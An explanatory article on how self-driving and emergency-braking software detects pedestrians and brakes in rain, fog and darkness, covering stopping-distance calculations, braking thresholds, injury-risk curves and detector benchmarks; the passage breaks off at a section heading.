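# Testing whether self-driving software detects pedestrians and brakes in time, in rain, fog, darkness and on wet roads

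## How a car detects a pedestrian and brakes, and what a test scenario is

Pedestrian collision avoidance is the ability of driving software to detect a person in the vehicle's path, predict where that person will go and brake in time. Two kinds of product use it. Pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB) assists a human driver by braking automatically when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in a driverless taxi, does all the driving within set conditions.

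In the United States, 6,272 pedestrians died in motor vehicle crashes in 2019, and 77 percent of pedestrian deaths happened in the dark, according to the 2024 braking rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*). Fog and rain scatter light before it reaches a camera. A wet road lowers the friction coefficient, the ratio of the greatest braking force to the vehicle's weight, so the same car needs more room to stop.

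### From the kerb to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) when a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead of it. The software that turns the car's sensor data into steering and braking is called the driving stack. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes its classical form as a sequence of modules for perception, prediction, planning and control.

A camera records the brightness and colour of light from each direction in enough detail to tell a person from a post. An ordinary camera does not measure distance, so software has to infer it, for instance from where the person's feet meet the road. Radar measures distance by timing the echo of a radio wave, and the shift in the echo's frequency gives the speed at which an object approaches or recedes. However, radar gives only a coarse outline of an object's shape. A person walking straight across the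 road also has almost no speed along the radar's line of sight, so by speed alone the echo resembles that of a parked car or a lamp post. Lidar times pulses of laser light to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points, which shows distance and shape but not colour. The PAEB cars that NHTSA tested for its rule had either a camera alone or a camera and radar, while many driverless taxis also have lidar.

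A detector, usually a neural network, then searches the sensor data for people. For each one it outputs a box and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the stack ignores boxes that score below a set threshold. A single box contains no information about movement, so a tracker links the boxes from successive moments into one moving object. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) measured what happens when that link breaks, but for a vehicle ahead on a highway rather than a pedestrian. If the system lost the vehicle for more than 0.4 seconds, the controller treated it as a new object when it reappeared. Braking then began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3 percent of runs ended in a collision. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 8 metres in 0.6 seconds.

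A predictor uses the tracked positions to extend the pedestrian's path a few seconds ahead. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) notes that predictors also use data about the surrounding scene, such as the lidar point cloud. The planner compares the predicted path with the car's own and selects a new trajectory, in this case one that ends in a stop. The drive-by-wire system then sends messages over the car's internal network to the units that control the brakes, as *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026) describes. The brakes need a moment to build pressure.

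Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026), in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, published the full set of numbers for a chain of this kind. Their research system drives with an end-to-end policy, a single trained network that turns camera images into a planned path, and they added a separate emergency brake. The brake keeps detections with a confidence above 0.5, projects the bottom of each box onto a flat road to estimate distance, and discards anything more than 1.3 metres to either side of the planned path. For the nearest remaining obstacle it takes the gap *d* and the closing speed *c*, and computes

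g = d − 2.5 m − 0.4 s × c

a = c² / 2g

Here *g* is the distance left after subtracting a safety gap and the distance covered during a 0.4-second delay, and *a* is the deceleration needed to bring the closing speed to zero within *g*. Emergency braking starts when *a* exceeds 3 m/s², or when no distance is left. For a car travelling at 50 km/h towards a person standing in the lane, braking starts about 40 metres away, 2.9 seconds before the car would otherwise hit them.

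A crossing pedestrian is harder for this design to handle because the braking system doesn't predict where people will walk. It ignores a person until they are within 1.3 metres of the car's planned path, and it needs six measurements, at ten images a second, to calculate the closing speed. By then the car is 7 metres closer.

### Why results for PAEB and for an ADS do not carry over

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels of automation that the industry uses. It excludes emergency braking from those levels because such braking intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. In an automated driving system (ADS), which covers Levels 3 to 5, crash avoidance is one of the system's functions.

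Missing a pedestrian is therefore a more serious failure in a driverless taxi than in a car with PAEB. When PAEB misses a pedestrian, the driver may still brake, and the outcome is no worse than in a car without the function. A PAEB system that responds to only half of all imminent collisions can still save many lives, but the same miss rate would be intolerable in a driverless taxi, which has no driver to brake when the software fails. Crash statistics for PAEB reflect the combined performance of driver and system, so they cannot show how well the system would perform alone.

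PAEB works in the last seconds before impact, and the US rule requires it only between 10 and 73 km/h. An ADS chooses the car's speed throughout the trip, so it can slow for someone who is still standing on the pavement and may seldom need an emergency stop. A good crash record for a driverless fleet is therefore no evidence that automatic emergency braking works in an ordinary car.

### Where to set the braking threshold

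Self-driving software needs a threshold for how much evidence is enough to brake. With a low threshold, the car brakes even when a detection or prediction is uncertain. This prevents more collisions but also causes more false braking, meaning emergency braking when no collision was coming. Some of the harm from false braking falls on the traffic behind. In 150 scenes simulated by Hiratsuka and colleagues, another vehicle ran into the back of the car in 15 scenes with the emergency brake switched off and 25 with it on.

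In several recent systems, catching most dangerous encounters also meant raising many false alarms. *Multi-Pedestrian Safety Warning at Urban Intersections Use Case of Digital Twin* (2026) tested a system that gives warnings but does not brake on 232 simulated pedestrians. The warnings were based on time to collision, the seconds left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction. The best threshold, 1.1 seconds, caught 95.8 percent of the dangerous encounters but raised a false alarm in 40 percent of the harmless ones.

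Lighting also affects the balance between missed obstacles and false confirmations. In *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026), a camera has to confirm each obstacle the radar reports. At the threshold chosen for use, the system confirmed 99.4 percent of real obstacles. About 77 percent of its confirmations were correct in daylight, but 27 percent in the evening, because street lights and reflective surfaces produced extra edges in the image. A test that counted only missed obstacles would not have shown this problem.

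*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a stricter design, which waits for several consecutive scans to agree before it brakes. In simulated crossings it braked in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions, about 76 percent, and braked falsely in 799 of 71,497 harmless cases, or 1.1 percent. The number of false stops for each correct one depends on how often each situation occurs in real driving. In the simulation, harmless crossings outnumbered avoidable collisions by about two to one. If the ratio on a real street were 10,000 to one, an illustrative figure, the same system would brake falsely about 150 times for every collision in which it braked correctly. The design is a last resort behind a main driving system that should deal with most crossings first, so the 24 percent it missed is not the miss rate of the whole vehicle.

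Regulators and carmakers disagree about how to balance preventing collisions against avoiding false braking. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, wanted the US rule to permit some contact in pedestrian tests above 30 km/h, arguing that this would reduce false braking. NHTSA replied that well-designed systems should not brake falsely, and added two tests. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. In the other, it passes between two stationary vehicles. The system must not add more than 0.25 g of braking in either test. Neither test involves a person, so a car that brakes hard for people waiting at the kerb could pass both. NHTSA calls the tests a baseline and "by no means comprehensive".

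In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (November 2026), NHTSA proposed moving the mandate's main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. It reported that model year 2025 cars still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, and it asked for data on false braking.

### One crossing pedestrian as a test scenario

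To test detection and braking, engineers use scenarios, which describe the road, the actors, their movements and the conditions so that others can repeat the test. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) set out the terms that most later work uses. A "logical" scenario gives its parameters ranges, while a "concrete" scenario gives each parameter one value. Only a concrete scenario can run as a test. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) lists two more levels above these, a plain-language description and a formal version of it.

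The pedestrian at the kerb might look like this:

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | 30 to 60 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Walking speed | 1 to 2 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| Car's time away when the pedestrian steps out | 1 to 3.5 s | 2 s |
| Light | day, dusk or street-lit night | street-lit night |
| Rain | 0 to 30 mm per hour | 10 mm per hour |

*1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) points out that the number of concrete cases grows quickly as parameters are added and the steps between their values get smaller. Seven car speeds, six walking speeds, six starting times, three kinds of light and four of rain give 3,024 cases. Testers can also assign probabilities to the values in each range, which *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) describes as a way of sampling cases. Without realistic probabilities, the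 share of cases that end in a collision is a poor guide to how often collisions would happen on a street.

A small change in one parameter can change whether the car should brake. Suppose the car's path begins 1.5 metres from the kerb and is 1.8 metres wide. In the concrete case above, the pedestrian has walked 2.8 metres when the car arrives and is in its path. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is 3 seconds away, they have walked 4.2 metres and are 0.9 metres clear of the path, so an emergency stop would count as false braking. A predictor that estimated their walking speed at 1.1 m/s instead of 1.4 m/s would place them at the edge of the path.

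### What counts as a pass

A concrete scenario becomes a test case once it has a pass criterion (*Efficient falsification approach for autonomous vehicle validation using a parameter optimisation technique*, 2020). The US rule uses the strictest criterion, under which the car must not touch the pedestrian dummy and gets no second attempt. The alternative is to limit the impact speed, which is the vehicle's speed when it touches the pedestrian. The Alliance proposed a limit of 25 km/h and said this would keep the risk of serious injury well below 10 percent.

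That figure depends heavily on the injury curve used. *HABIT* (2025), a set of pedestrian tests for driving software in the CARLA simulator, uses a published curve that gives an injury risk of about 24 percent at 25 km/h and 70 percent at 50 km/h. The curve is rough at low speeds, and gives a 4 percent risk even at zero speed. Still, with a gap that wide, it is hard to argue that impacts below a set speed limit are harmless.

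A criterion can also be too strict or too lenient. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) use the term false rejection for failing a car on a test its brakes could not have passed, for instance because the pedestrian appears inside the stopping distance. False acceptance means passing a car on a test that required no response. Even a car with no working sensors would not hit the pedestrian who steps out 3 seconds ahead, so that case can reveal false braking but cannot show that the car detects pedestrians.

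Driving software that passes a hard case can also fail an easier one. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available driving programs and found this problem in most of them. Testers therefore cannot safely try only the most extreme combinations of values in a logical scenario and assume that the software will pass the cases in between.

### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

Open-loop testing scores a component on fixed recordings. The tester compares the detector's boxes or the planner's path with what the recording shows, and the software's output doesn't affect the next image. In closed-loop testing, the output drives the vehicle and so changes what happens next. If the car brakes half a second late, the next image shows the pedestrian 7 metres closer.

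Tests on recordings and closed-loop tests can give different results for the same software. Hiratsuka and colleagues compared two versions of their driving network on recordings and found almost the same average error in the planned position, 0.337 and 0.341 metres. In closed-loop tests on 150 simulated scenes, the first version caused a collision in about 41 scenes per run and the second in 34, although the difference in their overall scores could have been due to chance. Adding the emergency brake reduced the number of scenes with a collision to 11. The gain for pedestrians on unfamiliar streets could be much smaller, because most of the original collisions were with slow or stationary vehicles and the researchers had tuned the brake on the same 150 scenes.

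### The kinds of evidence

The stopping-distance formula uses only speed, delay and friction to show whether any car, however good its software, had room to stop. Recorded sensor data can show how often a detector fails to detect a person in rain, fog or darkness, but not whether the car would have hit that person.

In a simulator, the driving software's actions affect what happens next, and Li and colleagues note that the tester has more control than on a closed course or a public road. An optimisation algorithm can search simulated scenarios for collisions that nobody thought to script, as researchers have done with Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Some of these experiments use ground-truth perception, in which the simulator gives the software the exact position of every object. They can find faults in prediction and planning, but they cannot test whether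 the software detects a pedestrian in fog, because it receives the pedestrian's position directly.

Tests on tracks and in weather halls use real sensors, brakes and tyres, with a dummy as the pedestrian. They show whether a particular car stops in a limited number of set situations. Crash records cover real streets in all weathers and can show whether fewer people get hurt, but they seldom show which part of the detection and braking process failed. Identifying that part requires reports by investigators who have reconstructed a single collision from the vehicle's own data, and one collision cannot show how common the failure is.

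## Calculating whether the car can stop in time

A car's speed, its delay before braking and the friction of the road determine whether it can stop before reaching a pedestrian. The calculation is the same for PAEB and an ADS, since neither can brake harder than the tyres allow. Rain, fog, darkness and glare reduce the distance at which the car detects the pedestrian, and a wet road increases the braking distance.

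### Stopping distance and impact speed

Before the brakes act, the car covers a distance of *v* × *t*, where *v* is its speed and *t* the delay. Braking then has to remove the car's kinetic energy, ½*mv*². The greatest braking force is *μmg*, where *μ* is the friction coefficient, *m* the car's mass and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Force times distance must equal the energy removed, so the mass cancels out:

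stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2 × μ × g)

At 50 km/h with a delay of 0.5 seconds, the car travels 6.9 metres before it starts to brake. It needs another 12.3 metres to stop at a friction coefficient of 0.8, a reasonable figure for dry asphalt, or 19.7 metres at 0.5, a figure for a wet road. The total stopping distance is about 19 metres on the dry road and 27 metres on the wet one.

If the car first detects the pedestrian at a distance *d* that is too short for a full stop, the same energy balance gives the speed that remains:

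impact speed = √(v² − 2 × μ × g × (d − v × t))

Suppose the car detects a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. It stops with 0.8 metres to spare on the dry road, but hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h on the wet road. Braking reduces the square of the car's speed by the same amount every metre, so most of the drop in speed comes in the last few metres before the car stops. On the wet road, the car hits the pedestrian before it can cover those metres.

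### How much grip a wet road leaves

*Real-time Object and Event Detection Service through Computer Vision and Edge Computing* (2025) lists friction coefficients of 0.7 to 0.8 for dry asphalt or concrete and 0.4 to 0.5 for wet. The worked case uses the top of each range.

Some tests measured much smaller losses. In *Experimental Study on Longitudinal Acceleration of Urban Buses and Coaches*, a city bus braking from 50 km/h reached an average peak deceleration of 7.96 m/s² on dry asphalt and 7.35 m/s² on wet asphalt, equivalent to friction coefficients of 0.81 and 0.75. The minibus in *Analysis of the Impact of Invisible Road Icing on Selected Parameters* stopped in 12.4 metres on dry asphalt, 11.1 metres on wet asphalt without puddles after rain, and 46.4 metres on a thin layer of ice.

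One reason for the gap is that friction depends on how much the tyre slips. A widely used tyre model describes the relation as

μ = c₁ × (1 − exp(−c₂ × s)) − c₃ × s

where *s* is 0 for a freely rolling wheel and 1 for a locked one. With the constants in *muSync-GS* (2026), a system that generates driving video with matching vehicle physics, friction peaks at 1.17 on dry asphalt and 0.80 on wet. For a locked wheel it falls to 0.76 and 0.51, close to the values in the friction table. Anti-lock brakes keep the tyres near the peak, so a modern car may stop much sooner on a wet road than a friction of 0.5 implies.

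Grip also depends on how much water is on the road. According to *Rubber Friction* (2025), at low sliding speeds the rubber usually squeezes out almost all the water where it touches the road, and grip stays close to its dry value. A friction of 0.5 is therefore best treated as a bad case, such as worn tyres or standing water. In the worked example, the car needs a friction of at least 0.75 to stop within 20 metres. If it braked as hard as the bus did on wet asphalt, it would hit the pedestrian at less than 4 km/h instead of 29 km/h.

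Software may also brake less hard than the road allows. A proposed amendment to the UN regulation on emergency braking in cars, UNECE's *UN R152* (2026), specifies a braking demand of at least 5.0 m/s². If the car in the example braked at only this minimum, it would need 26 metres to stop from 50 km/h, even on a dry road. Official tests can take place on very good surfaces. The Indian emergency-braking standard from the vehicle-testing centre ICAT (2026) defines a dry road with good adhesion as one that permits a deceleration of at least 9 m/s², or the vehicle's design maximum if that is lower. At 9 m/s², the car in the example would stop in under 18 metres.

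The formula gives a best case because it assumes that full braking force arrives at once and lasts until the car stops. *OSC2Runner* (2026) compared it with the vehicle physics of the CARLA simulator at 80 km/h, leaving out the delay. On dry asphalt, the formula gave 20.6 metres and the simulated car took 28.3 metres. With friction set to 0.4, the formula gave 70.5 metres and the simulated car took 125.4 metres. Stopping in 125.4 metres implies an average deceleration of 2.0 m/s², about half of what that friction permits, so the simulated brakes may explain part of the difference.

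### How long the car takes to respond

The delay runs from the moment a pedestrian steps into view until the brakes reach full force. Taylor (2024), in *Brake Response Times of Advanced Emergency Braking Systems*, timed it in cars with automatic emergency braking, using a dummy that emerged from behind a fence. Many published figures for driving software cover only part of this delay.

In *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, He and Shi (2025) measured an average of 0.52 seconds from perception to decision in a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. Passing messages between programs took about 0.37 seconds of this. A faster method of sharing data cut the total to 0.29 seconds, which shortens an emergency stop from 64 km/h by 4.1 metres.

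Neither total includes the time the brakes need to build pressure. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) assumes 0.2 seconds for this in its simulations, and another 0.2 seconds for tracking the pedestrian. Adding just the 0.2 seconds for the brakes to Autoware's original 0.52 seconds raises the dry stopping distance from 50 km/h to 22.3 metres. If the pedestrian is 20 metres away, the car now hits them at 22 km/h instead of stopping just short.

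Half a second is therefore a plausible delay, but a cautious calculation would assume a longer one. A student racing team's software took 0.28 seconds from end to end, compared with typical human reaction times of 0.6 to 0.7 seconds at the wheel, according to *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026).

Some newer driving models are far slower. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) timed publicly available models on an idle workstation graphics card. Conventional driving networks took 63 to 85 milliseconds to produce a plan. Models that also process language, or that predict how the scene will develop, took about 0.5 to 4.1 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 56 metres while the slowest model computes a plan, nearly three times the car's stopping distance on a dry road. A car that relied on such a model would need a separate, faster emergency brake, like the one Hiratsuka and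 colleagues added to their system.

### How late detection and a wet road combine

The table shows the impact speed for a car that starts at 50 km/h and has a delay of 0.5 seconds.

| Distance at first detection | Dry road, friction 0.8 | Wet road, friction 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | stops | stops |
| 25 m | stops | 14 km/h |
| 20 m | stops | 29 km/h |
| 15 m | 29 km/h | 38 km/h |
| 10 m | 43 km/h | 46 km/h |

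On a dry road, detecting the pedestrian at 15 metres instead of 20 has about the same effect as a wet road with detection at 20 metres. The formula multiplies friction by the distance left for braking. Later detection cuts that distance from 13.1 to 8.1 metres, or 38 percent, and a wet road cuts friction by almost the same proportion. When both happen, the square of the car's speed falls only about 39 percent as much as it would on a dry road with detection at 20 metres.

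At 10 metres the road surface hardly matters, because the car travels 6.9 of those metres while reacting. A tester who wets the track but tests in clear air and good light will therefore miss a large part of rain's effect, as will one who adds fog to a camera image but simulates the tyres with dry grip.

An ADS can use the same equation in reverse to choose a speed. If it can reliably detect pedestrians only within 20 metres, it can stop in time from up to 51 km/h on the dry road and 42 km/h on the wet one. For 15 metres, the limits are 43 and 36 km/h.

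### Fog

Fog droplets scatter away some of the light travelling from the pedestrian to the camera, and scatter daylight into its path. A dark coat therefore looks paler with distance until it blends into the background. Its contrast falls as exp(−*βd*), where *d* is the distance and *β* measures how strongly the fog scatters light. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which contrast drops to 5 percent, so *β* is about 3 divided by the visibility. For a visibility of 50 metres, *β* is 0.06 per metre.

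A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, on the way out and on the way back, so its return falls as exp(−2*βd*).

| Distance | Camera contrast, compared with clear air | Lidar return, compared with clear air |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 55% | 30% |
| 20 m | 30% | 9% |
| 30 m | 17% | 3% |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.25% |

When visibility is 50 metres, a camera may not detect pedestrians until they are closer than that. For example, a detector that needed 30 percent of the clear-air contrast would first detect them at 20 metres. The 30 percent is only an illustration, and tests on recorded images are needed to show how real detectors perform.

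A more powerful lidar adds much less range in the fog than in clear air. Even in clear air, the return from a person weakens with roughly the square of distance as the reflected light spreads out, and the fog weakens it further. A lidar that can just detect a dark coat at 100 metres in clear air would detect it at about 24 metres in the fog, and one with twice the clear-air range would detect it at 31 metres. The fog also reflects some of each pulse straight back, which can hide a weak return or produce false points.

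Fog degrades a camera's image more at night, because light from the headlamps must travel out and back through the fog, and the lit fog ahead of the car adds a bright haze to the image.

### Darkness and glare

On an unlit road, a camera depends on the headlamps. The light reaching a pedestrian falls with the square of the distance from the lamp. A lamp that sends 10,000 candela towards someone delivers 5 lux, a level commonly used in headlamp tests, at 45 metres. A coat that reflects 5 percent of the light must be at a third of the distance to look as bright as one that reflects 45 percent. If 45 metres were the farthest a camera could detect the paler coat, it would detect the darker one only at 15 metres, and the car would hit the wearer at 29 km/h even on a dry road.

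Low beams also point slightly downwards to avoid dazzling other drivers. With a typical slope of 1 percent, the upper edge of the beam from a lamp 65 centimetres above the road is 35 centimetres high 30 metres ahead of the car. The beam rises on the side nearest the kerb, so a pedestrian crossing from the opposite side may get little light above the shins until the car is close.

Glare also reduces contrast, because light from low sun or oncoming headlamps scatters inside the lens and windscreen and adds the same brightness to the person and the background. If the added light is as bright as the background, the contrast halves. At night, a wet road makes this worse by reflecting light from oncoming headlamps towards the camera and much of the car's own light away from it.

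### Rain

Rain in the air weakens light much less than dense fog does. Heavy rain of 25 millimetres per hour typically leaves a visibility of a kilometre or more, and with 1 kilometre of visibility, a pedestrian 20 metres away keeps 94 percent of their contrast. Drops on the windscreen can do more harm. A drop 3 millimetres wide, 10 centimetres in front of the camera, spans 1.7 degrees. A pedestrian half a metre wide spans 1.4 degrees at 20 metres, so a single drop can blur their full width. With one wiper stroke a second, a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres between strokes.

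*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments with artificial rain. Rain blurred camera images and changed the brightness and edges of objects, while lidar picked up false points and weaker echoes. Heavier rain did not always affect lidar more. In one experiment at 20 to 40 millimetres per hour, the echoes weakened but the number of points on the target hardly changed. In another, the number of points fell and then partly recovered at 120 millimetres per hour, which the researchers attributed to different nozzles producing different drops.

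Radar was generally more robust than either, although rain still caused some signal loss and false echoes. At the usual frequency of 77 gigahertz, its wavelength is about 4 millimetres. Fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller, so they barely disturb the wave. Raindrops are closer to the wavelength in size, so they weaken the signal more. In rain of 25 millimetres per hour, the standard formula of the International Telecommunication Union gives a loss of about 11 decibels per kilometre, or about a tenth of the radar's power over 20 metres and back.

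Radar still does not reliably recognise a crossing pedestrian, so a system that brakes only after the camera confirms a radar detection can brake too late in fog.

### A pedestrian hidden behind a parked car

When a parked car hides a pedestrian, better sensors add little detection distance, because they have no direct line of sight until the pedestrian steps out. The time available depends on how fast the pedestrian walks and how closely the moving car passes the parked one.

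Suppose the moving car passes 1 metre from the parked car, and a pedestrian walks out at 1.4 m/s. After 1 second they are 0.4 metres inside the car's path, and a car that hasn't braked reaches them at that moment. If *T* is this time and *a* the deceleration, the car can stop only if

v ≤ 2 × a × (T − t)

With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the limit is 28 km/h on the dry road and 18 km/h on the wet one. Above those speeds, the dry-road results are:

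| Approach speed | Delay | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 0.5 s | 33 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 0.2 s | 15 km/h |
| 40 km/h | 0.5 s | 22 km/h |
| 30 km/h | 0.5 s | 7 km/h |

The 0.2-second delay represents software that instantly detects the pedestrian and decides to brake, so the only delay is the time the brakes take to act. The car still hits the pedestrian harder than a car with an ordinary system approaching at 30 km/h. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) describes a study that applied hypothetical braking systems to US pedestrian crashes and found that shorter delays and earlier braking both avoided more collisions. But slowing down beforehand helps more reliably than any reduction in delay. A child running out at 2.8 m/s covers the same 1.4 metres in half a second, so a car with a half-second delay hits them before it has begun to slow down.

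Leaving more room also helps. Passing the parked car at a distance of 2 metres instead of 1 gives the car 0.7 seconds longer to stop, and raises the highest speed from which it can stop for the walking pedestrian on a dry road from 28 to 69 km/h. An ADS can do both when it approaches a row of parked cars, but with PAEB the driver has to do them.

### From impact speed to injury

To compare a collision at 29 km/h with one at 38 km/h, testers need an injury-risk curve. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, fitted one to 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle struck someone aged 16 or over. They defined a serious injury as a score of at least 3 on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 0 to 6, or death. For a pedestrian of average age and a vehicle of average height, their formula reduces to

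risk = 1 / (1 + exp(0.460 − 0.091 × (impact speed in km/h − 42.8)))

The full formula also includes age, sex and the height of the front edge of the bonnet. For an average vehicle, it gives these risks of serious injury:

| Impact speed | Aged 30 | Average age, 42 | Aged 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 km/h | 3% | 4% | 9% |
| 29 km/h | 11% | 15% | 29% |
| 38 km/h | 22% | 29% | 48% |
| 50 km/h | 46% | 55% | 73% |

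In the wet-road example, braking therefore cuts the average pedestrian's risk from 55 to 15 percent, even though the car still hits the pedestrian. If a test records only whether the car touched the dummy, this result and an impact at 50 km/h count as the same failure.

Carmakers wanted the US test to permit an impact speed of 25 km/h. At that speed, the new curve gives a risk of 11 percent for the average pedestrian and 22 percent for a 70-year-old. These risks are higher than the carmakers expected, but the risk for the average pedestrian is less than half of what the curve in *HABIT* gives.

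Vehicle height affects the risk much more at high speed than at low speed. Monfort and Mueller found that the risk at 24 km/h was 9 percent for a car of median height and 11 percent for a pickup truck of median height. At 56 km/h, the risks were 52 percent for the car and 91 percent for the pickup.

These percentages are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for age puts a 70-year-old's odds of serious injury at 1.5 to 10 times those of a 30-year-old in the same impact. Investigators estimated many of the impact speeds from physical evidence, and most of the crashes happened in cities. The databases also contained too many severe crashes, so the researchers weighted the crashes to match national figures. The formula omits much of what determines an injury. *Understanding the Role of Covariates* (Lindgren, Kleiven and Li, 2025) lists more than 40 factors that affect head injuries,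 including the pedestrian's posture and where the head strikes the car.

Other studies roughly agree on the speed at which the risk of serious injury reaches 10 percent. Most studies use this threshold, according to Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025). Monfort and Mueller put the speed at 24 km/h. Autoliv, a car safety equipment maker, reports 25 km/h from its researchers' study of German crashes, and the AAA Foundation found 26 km/h for severe injury in older US data. Estimates for deaths differ more. The risk of death reaches 10 percent at about 39 km/h in the older US data, 50 km/h in the new US curve and 56 km/h in the German one.

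## Pedestrian detectors tested on recorded sensor data

A stopping calculation uses an assumed distance at which the car first detects a pedestrian. Researchers measure how well detectors find people by running them on recordings of real streets in which annotators have drawn a box around each person. Most detectors in these tests are research models that use only a camera. Carmakers and driverless-taxi companies train their own detectors and often add other sensors, so the miss rates below do not directly describe any PAEB system or ADS in use.

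### Scoring a detector

A detector's box seldom matches the annotator's box exactly, so testers measure their overlap using intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Most tests count a pedestrian as detected if this figure reaches 0.5.

Suppose the annotator's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the overlap is 0.6 and the pedestrian counts as detected. If the detector's box is 14 pixels to the right, the overlap falls to 0.48, and the result counts as both a missed pedestrian and a false detection. If the person is half a metre wide, 14 pixels is only about 18 centimetres, which would rarely change whether the car should brake.

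The score also depends on the confidence threshold. Suppose four images contain five pedestrians, and a detector outputs six boxes with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30. The boxes at 0.70 and 0.40 are false. The other four each match a different pedestrian, and the detector misses the fifth pedestrian.

| Threshold | Pedestrians found | Miss rate | False detections per image | Precision |
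|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 of 5 | 60% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3 of 5 | 40% | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 4 of 5 | 20% | 0.5 | 67% |

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of pedestrians found, or 100 percent minus the miss rate. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted over all thresholds. Each pedestrian found in the example adds 0.2 to recall, so the average precision is 0.2 × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0) = 0.68.

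A car runs its detector at one confidence threshold at a time, and average precision does not show how many pedestrians the detector misses at that threshold. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians recorded in 31 European cities. When they raised the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75, the miss rate rose from 20 to 62 percent for YOLOv12-S, a small general-purpose detector, but only from 6 to 11 percent for Cascade R-CNN, a detector trained on pedestrians.

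### Real fog, rain and darkness

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five detectors only on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset. They then tested the detectors on images of real bad weather from another dataset, ACDC. The table shows average precision for people in clear daylight and how far it fell in each condition.

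| Detector | Clear daylight | Fall in fog | Fall in rain | Fall at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.64 | 10% | 24% | 35% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.63 | 10% | 24% | 35% |
| YOLOv8n | 0.53 | 13% | 27% | 42% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.49 | 9% | 21% | 37% |
| DETR | 0.19 | 11% | 27% | 49% |

All five detectors performed worst in darkness, mainly by missing more people rather than by making more false detections. YOLO11m's precision for people fell only from 75 percent in clear daylight to 74 percent at night, but its miss rate rose from 45 to 64 percent. Even the daylight miss rate is high, partly because the annotators also labelled small, distant people who pose no immediate danger.

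The small fall in fog is surprising, since dense fog reduces contrast far more than rain in the air does. The fog may have been thin, or the people may have been close to the camera. The fog images also contain only 238 people, compared with 1,826 in the rain images.

ACDC's images differ from the training images in streets and cameras as well as weather. All five detectors scored higher on buses in fog than in clear daylight. Fog cannot explain this, but chance may have contributed, because the fog images contain only 23 buses. ACDC pairs its bad-weather images with clear views of the same places, as Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*. Comparing the two could help separate the effect of weather from that of unfamiliar streets. The detectors had also never trained on bad weather, so the scores of a commercial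 detector trained on rain and darkness would probably drop less.

Lowering the threshold in the dark finds more of the pedestrians a detector would otherwise miss, but it also produces more false detections. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) used a general-purpose detector, YOLOv8x, and allowed it to miss at most 20 percent of objects of all kinds. With a threshold set on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36 percent at night. Bringing misses back down to 20 percent meant accepting between 43 and 117 false detections per image.

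They propose choosing the price in advance. Let λ be the number of false detections that a designer would accept to avoid one miss, and *p* the probability that a box contains a real object. Discarding the box has an expected cost of λ*p*, and keeping it costs 1 − *p*, so the system should keep the box if

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

A designer who would accept 19 false detections to avoid one miss should keep every box with at least a 5 percent probability of containing a pedestrian. This rule works only if the probabilities are accurate in the dark as well as in daylight. False braking is less common than false detections, because a box can trigger braking only if it lies near the car's path, and it usually has to persist over several images.

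### Weather painted onto clear images

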